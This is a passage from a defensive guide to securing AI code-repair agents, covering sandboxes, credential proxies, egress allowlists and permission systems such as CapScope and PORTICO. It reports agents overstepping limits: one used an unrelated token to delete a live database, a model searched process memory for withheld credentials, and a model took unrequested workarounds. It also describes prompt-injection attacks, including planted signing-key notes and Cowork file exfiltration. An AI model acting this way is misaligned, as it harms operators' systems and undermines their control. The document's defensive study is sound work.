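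The patch also omits Git's own configuration, which can name programs for Git to run. GitHub's specification describes a threat in which an agent leaves a folder with misleading Git configuration in the workspace, and a process holding a GitHub token later treats the folder as a genuine copy of a repository. The remedies include checking the compiler's list of expected copies first and, when a search is necessary, reading only a single configuration value, which doesn't start any hooks. GitHub concedes that a false address could still redirect a permitted operation to the wrong folder, so it recommends declaring every repository copy in advance.

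Using both controls makes sense for a repair job. Hooks and agent configuration should be read-only during the run, because programs may act on them immediately. Manifests can often stay writable until the patch check, if the sandbox confines whatever the package manager runs in the meantime.

### When the repair belongs in a protected file

Suppose a library causes the date fault, and the correct repair is to upgrade it in package.json and package-lock.json. Under the example's rules, the publishing job would drop package-lock.json and refuse package.json. To allow the upgrade, the operator would have to remove package-lock.json from excluded-files, add both files to allowed-files, and choose a policy other than "blocked".

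With "fallback-to-issue", the job creates an issue, an entry in the project's list of problems and tasks, instead of a pull request. The issue includes a warning, instructions to review the change carefully and a link for creating the pull request. A person then decides whether to proceed with the upgrade. The allowed-files check still applies, so an operator can send manifest changes to a person for review and still refuse changes to .claude/ or .github/. Refusing those changes also follows NVIDIA's rule, since anyone who wants a different hook has to edit it by hand.

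With "request-review", the job withholds any automatic merge the operator has configured and requires an independent review. GitHub cautions that a successful request for review doesn't prove that the repository's policy requires human approval. If it doesn't, someone could still merge the upgrade without reading it.

A rule on the repository itself can fill this gap. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) introduced rules that require named teams to approve changes to particular files or folders before they enter a protected branch. Its example requires two approvals for changes to workflow and YAML files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) suggests two reviews from a security team for changes to authentication code. A similar rule for package.json and package-lock.json would require someone responsible for dependencies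 to review every library upgrade, whether an agent or a colleague proposed it.

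## Keeping secrets away from the agent

Limits on secrets have to apply while the agent is running, because a check on the finished patch comes too late to stop a leak. They also have to restrict what the agent can read, which write limits barely do.

### Where a repair agent finds secrets

A repair agent can come across a secret without looking for one:

| Place | What it may hold | How a repair run reaches it |
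|---|---|---|
| A .env file in the project folder | Passwords and keys the program loads when it starts | The agent opens it to check a setting, or the tests load it |
| The home directory | Login keys in ~/.ssh, cloud keys in ~/.aws/credentials, Codex's own login in ~/.codex/auth.json | Any command running as the developer can open these files |
| Environment variables | Keys the operator has given to the job | Commands inherit them, and a failing program may print them |
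| The memory of other processes | Keys that a running program has loaded | On Linux, the /proc folder exposes details of running processes |
| Logs | Tokens that a tool printed in an error message | The agent reads the log of the failed CI run |
| Repository history | A key that somebody committed and later deleted | The agent searches old commits for the change that caused the fault |

The last row surprises people. Git keeps every committed version, so deleting a key from a file leaves it in the history.

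Exposed keys are common. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, which found about 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024. Of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned, 4.61% contained at least one. The paper cautions that this is a vendor's measurement and that a detected secret may no longer work. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets for 2025. These included 24,008 in configuration files for MCP, the protocol agents use to connect to outside tools, but only 2,117 of those (about 9%) were valid.

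These figures measure how many secrets are exposed in public code, not how often a repair agent reads or leaks one, and they omit private repositories and developers' home directories. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents in healthcare, describes an audit that comes closer to an agent's working conditions. The audit found credentials in shell startup files, configuration files that any user could read, and .env files in the agents' workspaces.

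### Exposure, leaks and misuse

A secret can enter the model's context, the text the model receives. If a failing test prints a database password, the harness appends the output to the prompt and sends it to the company that runs the model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) identifies printed output as a channel that existing secret detectors don't cover. The password may also end up in a saved transcript, since Codex keeps session files on disk unless the operator turns this off. Even if nobody misuses these copies, the operator has more places to clean up.

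Third-party code, such as a library's installation script, or the agent itself can also send a secret off the machine to someone who should not have it. GitHub warns that an agent hijacked through prompt injection could upload a secret to the web or encode it in a public issue, pull request or comment.

The third harm needs no leak at all. An agent can find a working credential and use it for something nobody authorised.

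In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, hit a credential mismatch while doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* relays the founder Jer Crane's account that the agent found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a live database volume and its backups at Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to Aembit, which sells access controls for software, the token was created for administrative work but could also delete storage volumes. Railway later said that offsite backups had survived (securityv0, 2026).

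The token went only to the service that had issued it, so a filter looking for stolen secrets might have found nothing wrong.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, describes earlier versions that searched /proc for credentials. In several cases the model inspected process memory and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API. This shows that a capable model can find withheld keys, though it is weaker evidence about what the model would do with them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relays Anthropic's caveat that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that the final model is "greatly improved".

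### Written rules and deny rules

The weakest defence is a sentence in the repair instructions, such as "do not open .env files or use credentials you were not given". It is easy to add and probably prevents some accidents. It can also forbid the misuse of credentials, which is hard to do with file-path rules.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 give a reason to keep secrets away from an agent rather than rely on it not to use them. Anthropic made computer tasks impossible to complete properly but left an improper shortcut available, such as credentials that would get the model past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to take the most blatant shortcuts, but it frequently used other workarounds, even when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) discouraged them. When asked to tag an issue in a repository that didn't exist, it created both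 the repository and the issue. This evidence is indirect because the tasks involved graphical programs rather than code repair.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a phishing exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the contents of the employee's AWS credentials file to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This rate applies to a malicious task that appeared to come from the user, not to an ordinary repair. Models are much better at resisting instructions hidden in other material. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one prompt-injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

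A written rule also has no effect on the programs the agent starts. A test script that loads .env never sees the prompt.

A deny rule on the harness's read tool is stronger than an instruction to the model, because the harness blocks the request whatever the model's reason for making it. If the operator denies access to .env, the model gets an error instead of the file. But the rule doesn't stop the test suite from opening .env when the model runs it, because the test suite doesn't use the read tool.

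In Claude Code, if the sandbox is on, a deny rule on reading a file also stops the test script from reading it, just as a deny rule on editing stops the script from changing it. With the sandbox off, the script can still open the file. An operator who tests the rule only by asking Claude to open .env would see a refusal in both cases.

### Read limits

Many sandboxes restrict writes tightly but leave most reads open. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer by default, and Anthropic warns that this includes ~/.aws/credentials and ~/.ssh. Codex's default is similarly broad. The defaults are this broad because compilers, libraries and language tools are spread across the machine, and a build fails if it can't read them.

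Anthropic gives this configuration for closing the home directory while keeping the project readable:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The dot stands for the project's top folder only if the configuration is in the project's settings file. In the user's settings file it stands for ~/.claude, so commands can't read a project in the home directory. That mistake is easy to notice. A less obvious problem is that Claude Code combines lists from all its settings files, so a developer's own allowRead entry can reopen a folder the organisation meant to close. Administrators can make Claude Code ignore such entries by turning on allowManagedReadPathsOnly.

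This limit would have stopped sandboxed commands from reading the credentials file in the phishing exercise. The built-in read tool runs outside the sandbox, so it needs a matching deny rule or a boundary around the whole process.

The limit gives less protection to secrets inside the project, because the agent has to read the project to repair it. A developer's working folder often contains a .env file, but a fresh checkout in CI usually doesn't, since most projects keep that file out of Git. The agent can also read the Git history that is downloaded with the project. OpenAI's archived recipe and its replacement both download the complete history, which a simple repair may not need. Fetching only the failing commit reduces the exposure, but the proper remedy for a key in the history is to revoke it.

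Bubblewrap normally gives sandboxed commands a fresh /proc folder that hides other processes. It can't do this inside an unprivileged container, so the operator has to turn on the weaker mode mentioned earlier, which Anthropic says exposes process information that the fresh folder would hide. An operator who turns it on just to get the sandbox running in CI may unknowingly remove a protection for keys in memory.

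Access to Docker can have a similar effect. Moritz Johner's team at first let PatchPilot, its agent for repairing vulnerable dependencies, use the Docker service of the machine it ran on. *We Gave an Agent Production Code Access and Then Tried to Sleep* (Johner, 2026) lists reading other processes' environments and memory among the risks. The team has moved away from that setup and is developing a replacement that runs the agent and its own Docker service inside a small virtual machine. Virtual machines can fail too. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) records a flaw through which Anthropic's desktop agent could escape its virtual machine and reach login keys and cloud credentials.

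### Removing secrets from the environment

Limiting an agent's file access does not stop it from reading environment variables. A sandboxed command in Claude Code inherits the variables of the process that started it, including any credentials. The CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB setting removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from the environment of commands that Claude Code starts. It would presumably not remove a password stored in a variable that the operator's company named itself.

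It is safer to give a secret only to the step that needs it. For CI systems other than GitHub's, OpenAI advises setting the API key only for the single command that starts Codex, and running no untrusted code in the same process environment. The step that installs libraries then can't leak the key, because it never receives it.

Removing secrets can't solve the whole problem, because the harness needs a key to authenticate with the model's provider. If the harness holds that key, the key is in the memory of a process on the same machine where the agent's commands run. The same is true of any other credential the job needs, such as a token for downloading the company's private libraries.

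### Adding the credential outside the agent's reach

A proxy is a program that relays requests between two others. A credential proxy lets the agent use a service without holding its key:

1. The agent sends a request, without a key, to the proxy.
2. The proxy checks whether its rules allow the request.
3. If they do, it adds the key and forwards the request to the service.
4. It returns the service's response to the agent.

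*Caging the Agents* places the proxy in a separate container beside the agent, where it also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent gains access to the proxy but not to the keys.

Most API keys are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has them. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, observe that an agent holding such a key can both use and reveal it. Their design instead gives the agent a non-transferable permission for a narrow action. They have built a prototype but only planned an evaluation, so the argument for the design does not yet rest on test results. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway for agents' tool calls and ranks three ways to stop an agent from bypassing it. It places a broker that alone holds the secrets above both a check of the agent's configuration and a locked-down network. With the broker, the agent's machine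 holds no key for a tool that bypasses the gateway to use.

A proxy prevents the agent from revealing a key but does not by itself prevent misuse. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the "confused deputy", a properly authenticated agent that an attacker's text misleads into using its privileges on the wrong target. Misuse can also happen without an attacker. If a proxy had added PocketOS's token to every request bound for Railway, the deletion would still have gone through.

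The proxy's rules therefore have to cover what the request does. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, Git authenticates to a proxy with a limited credential that works only with that proxy. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the request's content, for example that a push goes only to the configured branch. According to Anthropic, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after these checks.

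In PatchPilot, Johner's team gave the credentials for pushing changes, opening pull requests and starting CI to an ordinary program that follows fixed steps, while the agent only edits and checks files. An instruction hidden in a CI log can still lead to a bad edit, but the agent has no credential to publish it.

### The egress allowlist

An egress allowlist is the list of network destinations that sandboxed processes may contact. In Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks each connection's host name against the list. The list starts empty, and Claude Code asks the user when a command needs a new destination. For an unattended job, administrators can set allowManagedDomainsOnly, which blocks unlisted destinations without asking. Many repair jobs need to contact only a package registry, the server that the package manager downloads libraries from.

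NVIDIA treats controls on outbound network traffic as mandatory but only recommends limiting what the agent can read. This makes sense if the main concern is theft, because a stolen key is of little use to an attacker who can't receive it. NVIDIA also recommends sending host-name lookups only to trusted servers, since a lookup can carry data out.

The agent needs limits on both what it can read and where it can send data. It could send anything it reads to any allowed destination, and the model's provider is always one of them, so a key that enters the prompt reaches the provider. A read limit can prevent this for many files, but the agent must be able to read the source code and often some of the settings the tests use. If those files contain a secret, only the network limit can stop the agent from sending it to a server outside the allowlist.

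Write limits also help protect secrets. Anthropic warns that without them, a compromised agent could tamper with the system to gain network access. It advises operators to check that an exception to either the write limits or the network limits doesn't undo the other.

Claude Code's built-in proxy enforces its network allowlist using the host name that the process supplies, and it doesn't decrypt the traffic. It therefore can't distinguish a library download from an upload of the same size, and a process that misstates its destination may get past the list. Where these gaps matter, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. It also cautions against allowing broad domains such as github.com, where anyone can have an account.

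A researcher outside Anthropic found that an attacker could steal files through Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, even when its allowlist worked as designed. The allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which Cowork has to contact. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as granting access to every function available at that address. It fixed the problem by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

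Secrets can also leak through the repair itself, because the patch and the pull request are meant to leave the machine. GitHub therefore checks the agent's output for secrets before publishing it.

### The fault in OpenAI's recipe

OpenAI's archived recipe shows how a job can expose its credentials even when the agent runs in a sandbox. It set the OpenAI key as an environment variable for the whole job, so every step received it. The job also ran the project's own code and had permission to write to the repository and open pull requests.

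Some of that code ran outside Codex's sandbox. Before Codex started, the workflow installed the project's libraries, which may run their own scripts. After Codex stopped, the workflow ran the test suite, which may have included code the agent had just changed. The sandbox would normally have kept the agent's commands off the network, but neither of these steps had that restriction, and both had the key. The separate test step was the recipe's best feature for checking the repair, but it was also the riskiest part of the job in which to run untrusted code.

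OpenAI's guide adapted from the recipe had the same faults. It also logged Codex in with the key before the run, which presumably left a copy of the key on disk.

The replacement's two jobs have different access:

| | Job that makes the patch | Job that publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the repository | Read only | Write, and permission to open pull requests |
| OpenAI key | Given only to the Codex step | None |
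| Runs the project's code | Yes | No |
| Result | A patch file | A new branch and a pull request |

A hostile test in the patch job has no permission to push to the repository. The publishing job has that permission but only applies the patch, without installing libraries or running tests. The replacement also configures the checkout step not to keep its GitHub token, which otherwise stays available by default to later Git commands in the same job.

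The patch job still needs the OpenAI key, so the Codex action starts a proxy that holds it. But the proxy runs on the same machine as the agent's commands. On GitHub's Linux machines, a job can normally use sudo to run commands with administrator rights, which allow them to read another process's memory. The action therefore removes sudo before it starts Codex. OpenAI says this can't be undone for the rest of the job and protects secrets in memory. Codex's read-only mode doesn't replace this step, because it restricts file changes and network use but leaves the process with elevated privileges.

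The operator can instead run Codex under a separate account with few rights. On Windows, the action requires the "unsafe" strategy, which provides no such protection, so a repair job with a valuable key should run on Linux or macOS.

A later, Chinese-language version of the guide, OpenAI's *非交互模式*, recommends avoiding stored keys where possible. If the CI system already issues short-lived tokens that identify the job, Codex can authenticate with those. Unlike a stolen key, a stolen token soon stops working even if nobody revokes it.

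GitHub set a more ambitious aim for Agentic Workflows, which was to give agents "zero access to secrets". It keeps the model key in a container separate from the agent's, which adds the key to requests, and the credentials for outside tools in another. OpenAI also keeps the model key behind a proxy, but GitHub's separation is probably firmer because it doesn't depend on removing a privilege from a neighboring process.

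GitHub admits that this makes the agent somewhat less useful. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the project's setup, and copying all of that into a sealed container would duplicate existing work and require more network access. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's file system, with empty folders laid over selected paths. This hides only the files in those paths, so a credential in an unexpected place might still be readable, although the firewall would make it harder to send out.

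### Testing a repair that needs credentials

Some test suites can't run without credentials. Suppose the date fault appears on payment receipts, and the tests can't start unless the variable PAYMENTS_KEY has a value.

Often a dummy value is enough:

```
PAYMENTS_KEY=dummy-for-tests npm test
```

A dummy value works if the code only checks that the variable exists, or if the tests replace the payment service with a stand-in that returns prepared answers. The repair instructions should say that the value is fake and that the agent should report a rejected login instead of looking for another key. The PocketOS deletion began with a credential that didn't match. However, a dummy value can't reveal a fault in the login itself or a change in the real service's behaviour.

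A separate test service covers more. The operator can start a database with invented records and a password generated for that run, and add its address to the egress allowlist. If the database is started before the agent, the agent doesn't need access to Docker. A leaked password would give access only to the invented records. The test environment's credentials also have to be separate from those for the live system, and the agent must not be able to reach the live ones. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could reach a token that also worked on the live system.

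If the repair has to contact a real service, the job should use a short-lived token with the fewest permissions the test needs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that automatic expiry shortens the time a credential is exposed. Expiry can't prevent quick misuse. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, so a token that expires after ten minutes would have allowed it. Limiting the token's permissions gives better protection, for example by letting it read test payments but not issue refunds or delete records. A proxy can hold this token too, so the agent never sees it.

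A few faults appear only with a production credential. For these, the agent can prepare the patch using dummy values, and a person can review it before a separate job runs the test with the real key. Running the test automatically when the agent finishes would repeat the mistake in OpenAI's recipe, because unreviewed code would run with a live credential.

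## Setting permissions before the agent reads the repository

An agent that is restricted to src/, barred from changing protected files and denied access to secrets can still edit ordinary source files, because it has to edit them to repair code. An attacker can exploit this by using prompt injection to request an edit that all of those limits allow.

### Instructions planted in a repository

A repair agent has to read text that strangers wrote, such as comments, test output and documentation, in the same prompt as its own instructions. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of security research on AI-assisted programming, point out that nothing in the prompt enforces a separation between instructions and data. A filter can't reject every instruction it finds, because READMEs often include legitimate instructions, such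 as running an installation command. An attacker can also spread a request over several files so that each part looks normal.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, consider five places where injected text can reach a coding agent:

| Place | How the model comes to read it |
|---|---|
| README.md | The agent opens it to learn about the project |
| AGENTS.md | The harness loads it automatically |
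| Skill files (prompt templates stored in the project) | The agent uses them as guidance for a kind of task |
| Comments in source files | The agent reads the code |
| Test output | The harness adds it to the prompt |

In the main example, a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests of a login module. An attacker has planted a test fixture (code or data that prepares a test). When the tests run, the fixture prints an official-looking note saying that the project's signing key has changed and that the agent must write the new one into src/auth/keys.py to restore the build. The attacker chose the new key and can forge login tokens if the edit reaches the live system.

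A fixed list of forbidden actions doesn't block this edit, because such lists usually include .env files, login keys and commands such as sudo, and the edit involves none of them. An operator could add keys.py to the list, but the attacker could then ask for a change to another source file, perhaps the one that contains the fault.

Models have become better at ignoring malicious text, as Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7 showed, but persistent attackers still sometimes succeed. Bouras and colleagues therefore built CapScope, a system that checks whether the agent that read the text has permission to do what the text requests, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

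### How CapScope assigns permissions

CapScope divides a repair among several agents. An orchestrator plans the work and delegates subtasks to sub-agents, each of which has its own conversation with the model. Permissions reach them in this order:

1. Before any agent opens a file, the harness makes a separate model call that contains only the developer's request and the names of the project's files and folders. The model predicts which files and commands the whole task will need.
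2. The harness validates the prediction, turns it into a list of permissions called the ceiling, and freezes it. The orchestrator gets its own list for the calls it makes itself, which may be read-only.
3. When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent. The harness adds any that the sub-agent's role normally requires, then drops everything outside the ceiling.
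4. The harness checks each tool call against the list of the agent that made it. If no permission matches, the call fails and the model receives a refusal.

The harness keeps these lists outside the model's context. The model receives the contents of the repository's files only after the harness has fixed the maximum permissions, so the contents can't expand those permissions. File names are an exception because the model sees them when it makes its prediction. Bouras and colleagues did not test attacks through file names.

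They call each permission a capability and define it as a pair consisting of an effect type and a condition on the call's arguments:

```
capability = (effect, condition)

covers(capability, call):
    return call.effect == capability.effect
       and capability.condition(call.arguments)
```

The effect is read, write or execute. The condition for a read or write is that the resolved path is a particular file or lies inside a particular folder. The condition for a command is that it begins with an approved sequence of words, such as "pytest", a common Python test runner. The harness checks each part of a compound command separately, as in Claude Code.

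The harness also needs a rule for deciding whether a sub-agent's capability stays within the ceiling. A capability c' is within c if both have the same effect and c accepts every call that c' accepts:

```
c' is within c  if  effect(c') = effect(c)
                and for all arguments a:
                    condition(c', a) implies condition(c, a)
```

Permission to write anywhere in src/ covers writing to src/parser.py, but not the reverse. A sub-agent receives a requested permission only if it is covered by one in the ceiling, the maximum set of permissions allowed. Repeated delegation therefore can't produce a permission that the ceiling doesn't cover.

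### A test runner that cannot write

In the login example, the orchestrator delegates the test run to one sub-agent, the runner, and the repair to another, the patcher. The ceiling has to cover the work of both, but the runner needs only part of it:

| | Read | Write | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the task | The whole project | src/ | pytest and mypy, a type checker |
| Runner | tests/ | Nothing | pytest |

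The runner runs the tests, reads the attacker's note and tries to write the new key. The harness blocks the write because the runner has no write capability. The patcher can write to src/, but it does not receive the test output.

A single policy for the whole task can't let one step write to src/ while preventing the runner from doing so. It has to allow every action that any step requires, so the runner gets the same write access.

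The runner may still describe the note in its report to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator accepts the note and delegates the key change to the patcher, the patcher has permission to make it. The separation therefore removes only the direct route from the note to the edit.

A larger gap is that the fixture is code, so an attacker who can plant it could make it change keys.py when pytest runs, without involving a model. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that a sandbox remains necessary. The sandbox could close this gap only if it followed the same division, with src/ read-only for the runner and writable for the patcher. Without such a sandbox, CapScope is most useful against attackers who can add text, for example in a README, but not code.

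Common coding agents don't provide this division by default. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in which sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions, so splitting a repair among sub-agents in these products does not by itself limit the runner. Madatha's fixed tiers give agents different tools, but every tier with a shell also includes file editing, so none of them fits a runner.

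### The CapScope experiment

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with a failing test suite and one fault, such as an off-by-one error in a date range. They injected text into each of the five places in turn. The text asked the agent to run a project utility or write to a project file, which could be reasonable in another maintenance job but was unnecessary for the repair. The requested action left a unique marker on disk, so the researchers could tell whether it had happened without relying on the agent's account.

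The experiment compared CapScope with three other conditions. One had no permission checks, one applied a fixed set of deny rules to every agent, and one gave all agents a shared policy that a model had written for the task before reading any injected text. Every condition used the same orchestrator, runner, patcher and verifier (a sub-agent that reruns the tests), with qwen3.5-flash as the model. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 300 runs, or 75 per condition.

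| Condition | Injected action occurred | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission checks | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed deny rules | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed rules made almost no difference, as the login example suggests. The task policy helped by removing actions that no part of the repair needed. CapScope stopped most of the remaining injected actions, but it did not make the model less likely to propose them. With CapScope in place, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs.

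Attacks were most effective when placed in AGENTS.md. Under the shared task policy, attacks there succeeded in 11 of 15 runs, compared with seven each for the README and skill files and four each for source comments and test output. The three attacks that succeeded against CapScope all used AGENTS.md.

CapScope more than doubled the mean repair time compared with no checks. Part of the increase comes from a few very slow runs, since the median was 208 seconds and five runs reached the 900-second limit. Refusals also led to wasted work, because in 27 of the 34 runs in which the model proposed the injected action, it tried more than once and nobody was there to stop it. The experiment doesn't separate the time lost to these retries from the time needed to set up sub-agents and their permissions.

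The drop from 33 successful attacks to three is too large to attribute to chance. But the projects were tiny, and the model readily followed injected text. A more resistant model would probably attempt fewer of these actions, so CapScope would have less to prevent. The difference of four repairs between CapScope and no checks could be noise, and it is weak evidence about large repairs, where the necessary permissions are harder to predict.

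### Failed repairs and remaining attacks

CapScope's seven failed repairs had several causes:

- In two runs, the initial prediction omitted permission to write to the faulty source file, so the patcher couldn't make the fix.
- In two runs, the runner proposed the correct edit, but the workflow didn't pass it on to a sub-agent that was allowed to make it.
- In three runs, the tests passed but the session reached its time limit, which the scoring rules treated as a failure.

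Only the first two runs failed because the permission ceiling was too restrictive. Better coordination between the agents could have prevented the next two failures, and a longer time limit might have prevented the last three.

Bouras and colleagues trace the three successful attacks to permissions that the harness had granted. A sub-agent may receive broader permissions than its subtask requires, such as write access to a whole folder when it only needs to change one file. Injected text can also influence the subtask the orchestrator writes, leading the orchestrator or the harness to select the permission the attacker wants. This may explain why AGENTS.md was the remaining weak point, since the orchestrator normally encounters that file and also decides what to delegate.

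All of these actions were within the permission ceiling. A narrower ceiling could have prevented them, but more repairs might then fail for lack of a permission. Another option is to check the repository's rule file. *Aletheia* (2026) proposes testing whether the permissions the file requests are necessary for the intended task. For example, a file that asks the agent to read local credentials before changing a function would fail the test.

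### Withdrawing a permission when its step ends

A sub-agent in CapScope keeps its permissions for its whole session. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which withdraws a permission once the step that needed it ends. PORTICO relies on a contract, a file written before the run. The contract lists the agent's initial permissions, the further permissions it may request, the events that end the requested permissions, and the actions that are always forbidden.

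Suppose the task is to add an optional timeout setting to src/api.py and carry it through to src/serialization.py. The run could proceed as follows:

1. The agent starts with access to src/api.py, its test file and the command that runs those tests.
2. It tries to read notes/packaging.md. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests access to src/serialization.py, which the contract lists as available on request. PORTICO issues handles, which are temporary tokens for reading and writing that file.
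4. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the options it shows the model.
6. The agent tries to use an old handle, and PORTICO refuses.

The file's name may remain in the model's context, but the model can't open the file again without a new grant. Only an event from a trusted source can end or renew a permission. Examples are a passing test run that PORTICO started itself and a person's decision. The model's report that it has finished the step has no effect on the permission.

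Santos-Grueiro measured the benefit of withdrawing permissions by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse a permission, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six live tests with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, covering file writes, Git changes and network access, PORTICO blocked every late action and the other version carried out every one.

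The design made these results nearly certain, since withdrawal was the only difference between the versions. They confirm that PORTICO's mechanism works but don't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission in practice. Santos-Grueiro likewise presents the live tests as targeted checks, not estimates of how often attacks succeed.

The broader tests show more about how permission limits affect task completion. Santos-Grueiro ran 37 controlled coding tasks five times each, many of which needed files outside the initial permissions. With only those permissions, the agent completed 21% of the runs. With PORTICO's requests and withdrawals, it completed 87%, compared with 97% for a fixed allowlist that was the same for every task. PORTICO kept every run within its contract, compared with 92% for the allowlist. But the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted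 as a violation, so the perfect score mainly shows that PORTICO enforced its own rules.

Santos-Grueiro also tested 14 tasks on real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. All six configurations completed every task without a violation, even the one with full access, so the test shows that PORTICO can work with real projects but not that it improves safety. In supplementary tests with other models, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 cases, while the version that didn't withdraw permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or provided no way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't ask for a new one.

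An agent could often lose its permission before a repair is finished. An edit may pass a small set of tests but still cause the full suite to fail. If the permission ends the first time the small set passes, the agent needs a trusted way to get it back, such as a failing run of the full suite.

Withdrawal also doesn't stop an attack that arrives while the permission is active, because it only shortens the period in which injected text can use the permission. CapScope instead reduces the number of agents that have it. An operator could combine the two. A short-lived sub-agent already provides some of the benefit of withdrawal, because its permissions end with its session.

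### Predicting what a repair needs

CapScope and PORTICO require someone or something to predict the necessary permissions before the agent has found the fault. A request to fix the login tests doesn't show whether the fault is in the login module, a shared date function or a configuration file. If the permissions cover only the login module, the agent can't repair the date function, but if they cover all of src/, it can also replace the signing key.

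Models are not yet reliable at this prediction. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduced AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks in which a model must state which files the task needs to read, write or execute. According to the summary of the results in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026), frontier models withheld access that the task required and also granted access that it didn't. This is harder to correct than a consistent bias such as excessive caution, which an operator could offset by loosening all the predictions a little. When a model makes both errors, loosening its predictions adds more unnecessary permissions and tightening them blocks more necessary ones.

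Agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time. Training can reduce this. Tu and Tu trained a small model to complete tasks without exceeding the authority they required, which raised the share it completed this way from 64.36% to 98.48% on their own held-out tasks. On an outside benchmark, however, the trained model had no statistically detectable advantage over the untrained one when the prompt gave no guidance about permissions. Tu and Tu recommend using such training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes, not as a replacement.

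PORTICO contracts can name individual files, so a contract for the login repair could exclude keys.py even from the patcher's permissions. But the contract's author then has to predict which other files the repair might need. Eight templates covered the contracts in Santos-Grueiro's tests, which suggests that operators could reuse much of the work, although the study did not measure how long contracts take to write or review.

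When the prediction is uncertain, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) recommends leaning towards refusing high-risk tools and allowing low-risk ones. That works well for network access or administrator commands, which few repairs need. It is less helpful for source files, because the attacker's edit and the correct repair can require the same permission. Granting narrower access, such as to one file instead of a folder, reduces this overlap but can't remove it when the attacker targets the faulty file.

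Another approach is to judge each action when it happens instead of relying on a prediction. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or contacts a server. Fixed rules and earlier decisions settle the common cases. For the rest, a separate model assesses whether the call is necessary for the task and whether it is safe, and a refused call fails before it takes effect. This covers actions inside a test script, which CapScope's check of the command can't detect.

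In 340 attacks combined with real repair tasks, AgentBouncer reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. Without attacks, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did unsupervised, and the checks added 47 seconds per task. These figures aren't comparable with CapScope's, because most of the attacks aimed to steal data, harm others or damage the machine, for example by deleting a system password file. They don't show whether the judging model would flag a harmful edit to an ordinary source file. It would have to determine that changing a signing key is not part of repairing the login tests, and it bases its decision partly on the agent's explanation, which injected text may have influenced.

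It is usually better to start an unattended repair with permissions that are slightly too narrow. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, the job fails and somebody can rerun it with access to one more file. With permissions that are too broad, the agent may add a planted key that a reviewer merges without noticing. The operator can keep most of the agent's flexibility by allowing wide reads within the project and letting only the patcher write, and only to the files named in its subtask.

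## Forbidding new features and unrelated changes

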